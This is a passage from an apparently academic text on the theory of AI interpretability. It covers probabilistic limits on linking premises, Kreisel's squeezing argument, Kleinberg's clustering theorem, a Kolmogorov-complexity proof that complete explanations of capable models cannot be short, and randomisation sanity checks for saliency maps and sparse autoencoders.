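Usually we are sure neither that interpretability requires N nor that N fails. Probability theory has a version of the argument for this situation. The cases in which I and N both hold are among the cases in which N holds, so:

P(I) × P(N given I) = P(I and N) ≤ P(N)

Dividing by P(N given I) gives an upper limit on the probability that the model is interpretable:

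P(I) ≤ P(N) / P(N given I)

If N has a probability of 0.05, and would have a probability of 0.9 if the model were interpretable, then P(I), the probability that the model is interpretable, is at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. If interpretability certainly requires N, the limit is P(N). Wallmann and Kleiter prove this result in *Degradation in Probability Logic* (2014) and credit part of it to Wagner. They also show that these two probabilities alone don't justify a lower limit above zero.

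The formula also makes the critic's choice of condition clearer. With invented numbers, her three options might look like this:

| Condition | P(N) | P(N given I) | Upper limit on P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every decision | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Predicts at least 95% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.056 |
| Predicts better than a stranger | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A weaker condition raises both probabilities, so the lowest limit can come from somewhere in the middle.

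The formula is easy to misuse. Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus tollens has no general counterpart for probabilities, because a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself. His argument is consistent with the formula and shows why both numbers have to reflect the same evidence.

For example, suppose that 100 of a company's 200 models are interpretable, and that 90 of those 100 meet condition N. Of the other 100 models, 50 meet it. You pick a model at random and find that it doesn't meet N. Of the company's models, 60 fail N, and 10 of those are interpretable, so the probability that your model is interpretable is one in six. If you entered 0 for P(N) and 0.9 for P(N given I), you would wrongly conclude that it can't be interpretable. The figure of 0.9 was correct before you tested the model, but now that you know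 N fails, the probability of N is zero whether the model is interpretable or not.

The effect of failing N also depends on how many uninterpretable models meet it. If 95 of them met N instead of 50, only 15 models in total would fail it, and 10 of those would be interpretable. Failing N would then raise the probability of interpretability from one half to two thirds. Sober argues more generally that evidence is essentially comparative, favouring one hypothesis over another.

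The figures 0.05 and 0.9 therefore describe someone who has already taken the case against N into account, and who would still expect N to hold if the model turned out to be interpretable. In that case, she would sooner suspect a mistake in the refutation than in the linking premise. She can't reasonably do so if a computer has checked the proof that N is false and the proof clearly applies to the model. The model can then be interpretable only if the linking premise is false, so P(I) can't exceed the probability she now gives to its being false.

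Doubts also add up when the argument has several steps. Suppose interpretability leads to N through three steps, each of which has a 90% chance of holding if the model is interpretable. By a rule that Wallmann and Kleiter use for combining probabilities, the chance that all three hold is at least 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The upper limit on P(I) then rises from 0.056 to 0.05/0.7, or about 0.071. With ten such steps, the minimum chance that they all hold falls to zero, and the argument no longer limits P(I) unless we know more about how the steps are related.

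### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Sometimes we can find both a necessary and a sufficient condition for an informal concept. If a theorem shows that the two conditions are equivalent, we know exactly what the concept applies to. This is called a squeezing argument, and Kreisel gave the best-known example in 1967.

Kreisel's concept was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. In Smith's version, which covers arguments in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), there are three steps:

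1. If we can derive the conclusion from the premises in a standard proof system, the argument is valid, because every rule of the system preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the whole numbers.
3. If an argument has no counterexample among the whole numbers, we can derive its conclusion in the proof system. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel first established.

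The argument "All whales are mammals; Moby is a mammal; so Moby is a whale" has a counterexample among the whole numbers. If "whale" means a multiple of four, "mammal" means an even number and "Moby" means the number six, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The form of the argument therefore doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises.

The first two steps are informal, and the third is a theorem. Together they show that valid arguments, provable arguments and arguments with no numerical counterexample are the same arguments. Kreisel's critics thought the informal notion of validity was, in his words, "so vague that it is absurd to ask for a proof". According to Dean and Kurokawa, he replied that mathematicians had long used it freely and surely.

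It is easy to find a sufficient condition and a necessary condition, even for a vague concept. Smith points out that every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet. But not every man over five feet is over seven feet, so these two conditions don't settle whether a man between those heights is tall.

Smith also argues, contrary to the philosopher Hartry Field's reading, that Kreisel's argument doesn't start from our raw intuitions about validity. Those intuitions don't settle, for example, whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid or whether a contradiction implies everything. Someone has to answer such questions before the informal notion is definite enough for a squeezing argument.

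An argument like Kreisel's is a long way off for interpretability. Kreisel could assume that mathematicians agreed about which inferences were valid, whereas Lipton and Räz disagree even about how interpretable linear models are. Interpretability also comes in degrees and depends on the person. A concept with borderline cases can't coincide with a sharply defined one, so we would first have to fix the user, the purpose and a threshold.

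Even then, we would need a sufficient condition that covers more than the easiest cases. A formula that adds two familiar inputs is interpretable to anyone who can do the sum, but few models are that simple. The four symmetries that Barbiero and colleagues propose would cover far more, but the tumour network meets all four and the radiologist still doesn't understand how it processes a scan. Nobody has proved that every model meeting a plausible necessary condition also meets a plausible sufficient one.

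### Kleinberg's theorem about clustering

A theorem can be correct even though people come to reject the conclusion they first drew from it. This happened with an earlier argument in machine learning about clustering, which means sorting items into groups of similar items. For example, a clustering method might use the distances between houses to sort them into villages.

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three conditions on such a method:

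- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same number, as when we switch from miles to kilometres, doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness.** For every possible way to group the houses, there are some distances that make the method produce it.
- **Consistency.** If houses in the same group move closer together, or houses in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

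Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three. If one did, then by richness there would be a map A on which it puts every house in its own group, and a map B on which it puts at least two houses together. We can enlarge map B until every two houses are further apart than they are on map A. By scale invariance, the method still puts those two houses together. But we could also have made the enlarged map from map A by moving separate groups further apart, so by consistency the method must also keep every house in its own group, which is a contradiction.

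*Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* shows how a sensible-looking rule breaks consistency. In a simple version, the rule joins any two houses that are no farther apart than half the largest distance on the map. If three houses are all 1 km from each other, the rule keeps them separate. If two of them are then moved until they are 2 km apart, with the third halfway between them, half the largest distance becomes 1 km. The rule now joins all three, even though no two houses have moved closer together.

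Nothing can meet all three conditions, so if clustering required them all, it would be impossible. According to Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), people often interpreted the theorem as showing that nobody can define clustering, or even that there can be no general theory of it. But we should be more confident that the methods people use every day count as clustering than that clustering requires Kleinberg's conditions. Kleinberg had also shown that for any two of the conditions, some natural method meets both. Each of these methods must break the third condition, so none of the three is necessary for being a natural clustering method.

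Ackerman and Ben-David locate the problem in consistency. The intuition behind it is that a grouping doesn't get worse when its groups become tighter and further apart. The formal condition also requires that no other grouping becomes better than it. If six evenly spaced villages drift apart until they form three pairs, the six are as distinct as ever, but three groups may now be the better description. *Clustering Redemption*, from 2018, describes the reverse case, in which the houses of one village move closer together and form two hamlets. It may then be natural to count one more group, but consistency forbids it. So "consistency" has different meanings in the intuition and the proof, which is the same mistake as with "predict" in the chess example.

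Their remedy was to apply the conditions to a score for groupings instead of to the method that picks a grouping. Consistency then requires only that a grouping's score get no worse when its groups become tighter or move apart. To show that the three revised conditions are compatible, they gave a score that meets them all. One house in each group serves as its centre. The score is the average, over all the other houses, of the distance to the nearest centre divided by the distance to the second nearest. The centres are the ones that make this average lowest, and a lower score means a better grouping.

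For instance, suppose four houses stand along a road at 0, 1, 10 and 11 km, grouped into two pairs. With centres at 0 and 11, the other two houses each have a ratio of 1/10, so the score is 0.1. Doubling all the distances leaves it at 0.1. If the second pair moves to 20 and 21 km, the score improves to 0.05.

Kleinberg's theorem still holds. Always picking the grouping with the best score is itself a clustering method, so it must break one of his original conditions. Ackerman and Ben-David deny only that breaking one disqualifies the method.

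They also found that their three revised conditions allowed some absurd scores, such as one that doubles whenever two particular houses are in different groups. They therefore added a fourth condition, that the score not depend on which house is which. They couldn't prove that every reasonable score meets all four conditions, because nobody has defined "reasonable". Instead, they checked the conditions against several natural scores.

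The same check applies to linking premises about interpretability. "Interpretable models are monotone" fails for the small decision tree that prices apartments by the age of the building, although it sounds plausible for a credit score. Anyone can follow that tree, even though its prices fall and then rise with age.

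## A proof that complete explanations cannot be short

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang proved that if a model performs well at a complicated task, no explanation of it can be both complete and short. To connect this result to human understanding, they assume that people can understand an explanation only if it is short. The theorem holds, but it rules out far more for some models than for others. For a model that answers only yes or no, the published version rules out nothing.

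### Kolmogorov complexity and perplexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

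The complexity of a text depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, since adding a translator to a program lets us run it in another language. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity but no lower limit, because a shorter program might still exist.

Suzuki and Wang use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the output y from the input x. If the task is to repeat the user's question, C(y | x) is tiny, however long the question is. If the task is to give a stranger's telephone number, the program has to contain the number.

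Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gives the correct output a probability of Q(y | x), its perplexity on that output is 1/Q(y | x), so a probability of 1/8 means a perplexity of 8. The base-2 logarithm of this number, the log perplexity, is more convenient because it is measured in bits. A perplexity of 8 is 3 bits, so a 100-word reply in which the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 300 bits. A model that is certain of the correct output has a log perplexity of zero.

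### The four conditions

Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma because it shows that four conditions can't all hold at once. Each condition has a formal proxy, and any three are easy to satisfy together.

| Condition | Formal stand-in | Example that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| The task is complex | The average of C(y \| x) is high | A model that repeats the user's question, as it should |
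| The model performs well | Its average log perplexity is low | A model that answers every question with "I am an AI" |
| The explanation is interpretable | The explanation is short | A good chatbot, explained by its code and parameters |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A fixed program can recover all the model's output probabilities from it | A good chatbot, explained by a brief summary of its habits |

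All but the last of these examples come from Suzuki and Wang's slides presenting the theorem. The definition of a model includes anything that runs on a computer, with or without random numbers, so it covers chatbots and image generators.

The fixed program in the last row is called the interpreter. Without it, we could label one model "A" and another "B", and each label would uniquely identify its model without explaining anything. The interpreter must compute the probability of each model output from the explanation alone, to any precision we ask for.

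### The inequality and its proof

Let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. For every model, every input x and every output y:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − k

In words, the model's log perplexity on the output, the length of the explanation and a small logarithmic term add up to at least the complexity of the output given the input, minus a constant k. This constant depends on the interpreter and the programming language, but not on the model, the input or the output.

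Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model's log perplexity on it is 1,000 bits. Then a complete explanation of the model's behaviour on that input needs about 9,000 bits, minus the constant. At seven bits per character, that is about 1,300 characters.

The proof describes the output in two parts, the explanation and a correction. Imagine a model that answers "yes" with probability 1/2, "no" with probability 1/4, and "maybe" or "unsure" with probability 1/8 each. Anyone who knows these probabilities can use short codes for likely answers and longer ones for unlikely answers:

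| Answer | Probability | Log perplexity | Interval | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| no | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 |
| maybe | 1/8 | 3 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 110 |
| unsure | 1/8 | 3 | 0.875 to 1 | 111 |

In general, the construction goes as follows:

1. The interpreter reads the explanation and works out the probability of every possible output for the input x.
2. A program lays the outputs along a line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as wide as its probability.
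3. To pick out y, we name a point in its interval in binary. Narrow intervals take more digits. With Suzuki and Wang's method, the number of digits exceeds the log perplexity by at most four.
4. Given the explanation and these digits, the program rebuilds the intervals, finds the one that contains the point, and prints y.

We now have a program that prints y from x. Its length is at least C(y | x), the length of the shortest such program, which gives the inequality. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the digits begin. The constant covers the interpreter, the decoding instructions and a few technical conversions.

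The inequality holds for every input and output, so it also holds for averages. It applies to global explanations too, because they give the model's probabilities for every input, including x.

### How much the perplexity leaves for the explanation

The theorem only requires the explanation to be as long as the difference between the output's complexity and the model's log perplexity. If there is no difference, the theorem sets no minimum length.

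Suzuki and Wang couldn't replace Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, a more familiar measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a task is the lowest average log perplexity any model can achieve. If entropy were on the right-hand side of the inequality, the perplexity term alone would always be large enough to satisfy it, and the inequality would imply nothing about the explanation.

Their Proposition 7 shows that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. Suppose the correct output is always the same patternless text of a million bits. The entropy is zero because the answer is certain. A model that always produces the text has a log perplexity of zero, so a complete explanation has to supply about a million bits, which in effect means containing the text.

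So such a gap can exist, but a complex task doesn't guarantee one. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) provides a good test case, an artificial language with 60 words and six-word sentences. A model that gives every six-word sequence the same probability needs 35.44 bits per sentence. In one version, the rules allow two million sentences, all equally likely, so even a model that captures the rules perfectly needs 20.93 bits.

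A thousand such sentences have a complexity of roughly 21,000 bits, and the perfect model's log perplexity on them is also about 21,000 bits. Yet a short list of the word categories and the two permitted orders explains this model completely. The example contradicts the informal version of the theorem if "good" means "as good as possible", but not the theorem itself, which counts performance as good only if the log perplexity is low in absolute terms. In open-ended tasks such as writing a story, part of even the best model's log perplexity comes from having many acceptable choices, and that part requires no explanation.

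An appendix to the paper examines measuring a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. This fails for a different reason, which is that complex true probabilities don't force good models to have long explanations. The true probabilities could match a simple model's except that a tiny amount has moved from one output to an obscure output that takes a very long program to describe. A program for the true probabilities could find the obscure output by searching for the first output whose probability is higher than the model's, so it must be about as long as a description of that output. The true probabilities are therefore extremely complex, yet the simple model predicts almost as well as any model could.

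### Does an interpretable explanation have to be short?

The linking premise rests on figures for reading and memory. People read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters per word. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone who read day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which they call extremely small by 2026 standards, holds 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, which would take 14 years to read at that rate. People can memorise far less than they can read. The world record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

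This is a convincing case against treating the list of parameters as an interpretable explanation, since nobody would claim to understand an explanation that takes 14 years of nonstop reading. The premise is therefore hard to deny if "short" means under a few billion bits. But it is false if "short" means under a few thousand, because people understand books, and a 300-page book contains a few million bits.

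One objection is that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular. Anyone can grasp a million repetitions of "01", even though they take up two million characters. Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line program. Since the theorem rules out every short explanation, it also rules out long ones that could be shortened. This reply works because the inequality sets a minimum length for even the shortest complete explanation.

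### One output at a time

An output's complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant, because a program can always store the output and print it. This limits what the inequality can show.

If a model answers yes or no, each answer has a complexity of at most one bit plus a constant. The inequality then sets almost no minimum length for the explanation, even for a network with billions of parameters. Averaging over many inputs doesn't raise the minimum, because it is negligible for each input. The published theorem therefore doesn't rule out short explanations for loan decisions or for scans labelled "tumour" or "no tumour".

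Longer outputs can require longer explanations, but not much longer. If a model always writes the same 1,000-word report for the same patient, then "For this patient, the model writes the following report", followed by the report, is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that input. It takes about four minutes to read. It doesn't tell the doctor why the model wrote the report, but Suzuki and Wang's definition of complete faithfulness doesn't require a reason.

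They do offer a way to demand more, which is to treat the model's internal values as part of the output that the explanation must account for. The output of a yes-or-no network then becomes a list of perhaps a million numbers, and the inequality can require a long explanation after all. But few people who ask why a network labelled a scan "tumour" want an account that reproduces every internal number exactly.

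The premise is safest for explanations billions of bits long, but the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation of one output is at most roughly the length of that output. If people can read the output, the theorem doesn't show that they couldn't read the explanation.

### Many outputs at once

We can get a much stronger result for global explanations from the same proof. Instead of describing one output, we describe a long list of them. The program needs only one copy of the global explanation, because the explanation gives the probabilities for every input. For N inputs and outputs:

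(sum of the N log perplexities) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N) − k

This is Suzuki and Wang's theorem applied to a model that takes a list of questions and returns a list of answers. The right-hand side can now grow with the number of answers, even if each answer is a single bit.

A bank's model might decide on loans from 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. If its decisions on all possible applicants follow no pattern, the full list of decisions has a complexity of about 1.07 billion bits, and a complete explanation needs that many. Reading it would take more than three months without a break. But if the model approves everyone with at least 20 yeses and rejects everyone else, one sentence explains it completely. The length of a complete explanation depends on how much patternless detail the decisions contain, and the number of possible applicants only sets the maximum.

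Large language models store plenty of such detail. Suppose a model has stored the birthdays of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each birthday takes about 15 bits to specify, so a complete explanation needs about 15 million bits for these facts alone. Even in the most compact form possible, they would take more than a day of nonstop reading.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates how much a language model can hold by measuring how much the trained model helps compress its training data. The estimate is 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. The inequality uses the same quantity, the number of bits saved, which is the gap between the complexity of the data and the model's log perplexity. If a model with 7 billion parameters filled this capacity with patternless data, a complete explanation would need about 25 billion bits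 and take six years to read nonstop. The premise about shortness is very hard to deny for an explanation of that length.

A real chatbot's figure might be lower, because its training data has patterns that a clever explanation could use. Nobody can calculate how much lower, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a practical task. They point out that the quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could do what large language models do, but they hypothesize that no such program exists. Their evidence is that nobody managed to generate good text before large models arrived. This evidence is reasonable, but applying the theorem to a real chatbot still depends on an empirical guess.

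The guess seems likely to be right for a global explanation of a large model. The birthdays alone illustrate it on a small scale, and a chatbot stores far more information than birthdays.

### Approximate explanations

Complete faithfulness is so strict a standard that an explanation fails it by getting one probability wrong in the tenth decimal place. Suzuki and Wang leave weaker standards for future work, but their proof already partly settles whether explanations can be short under those standards.

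An explanation that gives slightly wrong probabilities is itself a model, so we can use it in the two-part description too. The inequality then holds with the explanation's log perplexity in place of the model's. Suppose the explanation never gives an output less than half the probability that the model gives it. Each output then takes at most one extra bit to encode. If a model reliably gives 1,000 answers, each with 500 bits of patternless detail, a complete explanation needs about 500,000 bits and an approximate one still needs about 499,000. So tolerating small errors in the probabilities hardly shortens the explanation when the answers are long. Yes-or-no answers contain only one bit each, so allowing one extra bit per answer removes the requirement entirely.

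Leaving things out helps much more. The obscure output in Suzuki and Wang's appendix is an extreme case. If a bank deployed a model with the more complex probabilities, a complete explanation would have to identify that output. A short explanation of the simpler model would describe the deployed one with only two tiny errors. Similarly, "it usually gets famous people's birthdays right" leaves out a million dates but is enough for most users.

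Suzuki and Wang recommend explanations of this kind, which cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They add that people could use a model simple enough to explain completely where a weaker one would do. They also conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. "Always" goes too far, since a credit score that adds up four familiar inputs is completely explained by its formula.

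### Reading in parts and with tools

A hospital program takes a patient's name and prints their date of birth from a database. Anyone can understand this program. But a complete explanation has to include the database, which might hold millions of dates that follow no pattern. So people can understand a model that has no short complete explanation.

Suzuki and Wang could correctly answer that "it looks the date up in the database" is incomplete without the database, and that they predicted this incompleteness. But their theorem is about complete explanations. Concluding that a model is not interpretable would require a second linking premise, that people understand a model only if they have a complete explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang don't draw that conclusion, and the hospital program is a counterexample to the premise it requires.

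People also read long explanations in parts. No engineer reads every design document for an airliner, but a team can divide them up. A thousand people reading without a break could get through 56 billion bits in about five days, though probably none of them would then understand the whole. Dividing an explanation works well if its parts are independent, as dates of birth are, and badly if the meaning of each part depends on all the others.

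Tools change the calculation differently, through the constant k, which includes the interpreter's length. The interpreter can be any program, and Suzuki and Wang mention that a language model would qualify. If the interpreter contains a copy of the civil register, "it gives the correct date of birth" is a complete explanation of a model that can give everyone's birthday. The millions of bits are then in the interpreter, where they don't count toward the explanation's length. If the interpreter is a language model of 56 billion bits, k is larger than any explanation the inequality could require for a model of the same size, so the inequality sets no minimum length.

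Whether this is cheating depends on the tool. A reader who consults the civil register knows what it contains and how to check an entry, but one who relies on a second language model to unpack the explanation has to understand that model as well as the first.

Finally, Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run. The rules of chess and an instruction to find the best move against perfect play completely explain a perfect chess program that breaks ties by a fixed rule. This explanation is short, but no person could use it to work out a move. Similarly, a 100-page proof can have low complexity given the theorem, because a short program can search all possible texts in order until it finds a valid proof. Tasks that are hard only because they require a lot of calculation therefore count as simple. Suzuki and Wang suggest that a version with time limits might be more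 informative about current models, which reuse the same parameters many times for each output.

### Rao's complexity gap theorem

A year earlier, Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, had also used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that explanations have limits. He treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. He defines the functions people can interpret as those whose complexity is below some threshold. Unlike Suzuki and Wang, he therefore has to accept that every short program is interpretable, including one that scrambles its input beyond recognition.

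He proves in his complexity gap theorem that if g is significantly less complex than f, the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and would therefore have the same complexity.

This follows immediately from treating complexity as a property of the function. Two functions that differ in complexity must be different functions, just as an even number and an odd number must be different numbers. Rao's result that a perfect explanation must be as complex as the model is equally direct. Neither result involves the model's task or how well it performs. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does connect these things, which requires the coding argument.

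The gap theorem also doesn't limit how often the explanation is wrong. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article about Rao's paper, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simpler explanation might match the model on every scan a clinic will ever see and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The article adds that relying on such an explanation is safe only while the model receives the same kinds of input, because a new group of patients or an adversary could introduce inputs on which the explanation fails.

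Rao then argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error becomes more than negligible once the model is complex enough. His theorems show only that the largest error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs, and that difference doesn't grow with the model's complexity. If the outputs are prices in cents, the guaranteed error is one cent on one input. Rao also treats unlimited capability as if it meant unlimited complexity. But a random table of answers is very complex and useless, and a program that plays perfect chess can be short.

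He suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. But an incomplete explanation can be enough to interpret an output, so the theorem doesn't show that the demands contradict each other.

One of Rao's theorems would be much more informative about approximate explanations, but it is false as stated. It concerns random functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. A full table of answers has 2ⁿ entries. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But we could list three quarters of the answers and give the more common of the remaining answers for every other input. This explanation is about 25% shorter than the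 table but is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that any given one does well. The product is small only if the explanation is shorter than about 18% of the table. With that correction, the argument works. For a random function of 20 inputs, the table has about a million entries, and any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of them. So even a roughly faithful explanation of a random function has to be long. A model that has learned real patterns is not a random function, and how much a rough explanation of it can leave out depends on how much of its behaviour those patterns cover.

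## Tests that a sound explanation should pass

Researchers also reject methods of explaining models by showing through experiment, rather than proof, that the methods fail a necessary condition. For example, suppose a hospital replaced its diagnostic network with an untrained one and the explanations of its diagnoses stayed the same. Those explanations could hardly have been about the original network, although if they had changed, that wouldn't have proved them right.

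### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to the pictures that show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They ran two tests:

- **Random weights.** Replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compare the maps before and after.
- **Random labels.** Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them, and compare the two networks' maps. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

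The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. On image classifiers, gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests.

Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

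The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, depended on the measure. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores was still similar. But each score also has a sign, which indicates whether the pixel counts for or against the chosen class. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

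Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails their tests is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it. They didn't intend their results as a final judgment on any method.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A saliency map can be the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a map that highlights it might be right in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps would differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but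 both photographs for a random one.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The original failures still matter to an engineer checking an ordinary image classifier, because a map that looks the same for a working network and a ruined one can't help her tell them apart. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests but suspect the condition is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

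Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different test reversed the ranking. They blurred the regions each map marked as most important and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

They trace part of the conflict to how researchers measure change. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, the extent to which they are bright and dark in the same places. Random static has no covariance with anything, so a method that ignored the network and printed fresh static every time would score very well. Gradient maps are noisy, which raises their scores in the same way.

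The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that let signals bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either. They recommend using the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

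A method whose explanations change when the network's weights change needs a further check, because a method that outputs random static would also pass that test. Running the method twice on the same network would expose the static, which would change even though the network hadn't. A method that passes both checks does depend on the weights, but it may use them in a useless way, such as to shuffle the pixels.

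### Labelled features in untrained language models

The same approach has since reached sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a sum of features:

activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each z is how active that feature is on the current text. Most z's are zero. There can be tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "legal terms". A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

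In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed automated interpretability scores for the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word.

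In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in smaller models. The random networks had learned nothing, like the untrained Pythia models in which Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps "found" an algorithm.

The features in trained and untrained networks differed. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. Such a feature is easy to label and predict because it tracks a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many words and still had accurate labels. In untrained networks, features continued to respond to only one or a few words.

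This suggests that the autoencoder may have described the random network correctly. Random weights can preserve the differences between words, so "active on *trainers*" could accurately describe activity inside the network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against autoencoders. A high average score doesn't show that the features come from anything the network learned, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't show that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn.

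### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data fairly well without recovering most of the features that produced it.

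Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions. The second had random rules for when each feature becomes active, and could learn only the threshold and the directions. The third started with random directions and could adjust them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

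| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions random | Activation rules random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The two rows come from different types of autoencoder. The version with directions kept near random had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version.

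Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the table shows this only for the version that could adjust its directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction that starts at right angles to a useful feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. Two random directions in a space this large almost always have a similarity close to 0. The close scores therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

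A different measure gives better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that good results on the standard measures may be necessary for a meaningful set of features but are not sufficient. It tests how well texts can be classified using only the feature that best tracks a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.50. The version with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. That version could still learn when to activate each feature, but the version with random activation rules also scored 0.65. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their conclusion as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general.

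### When an explanation should stay the same

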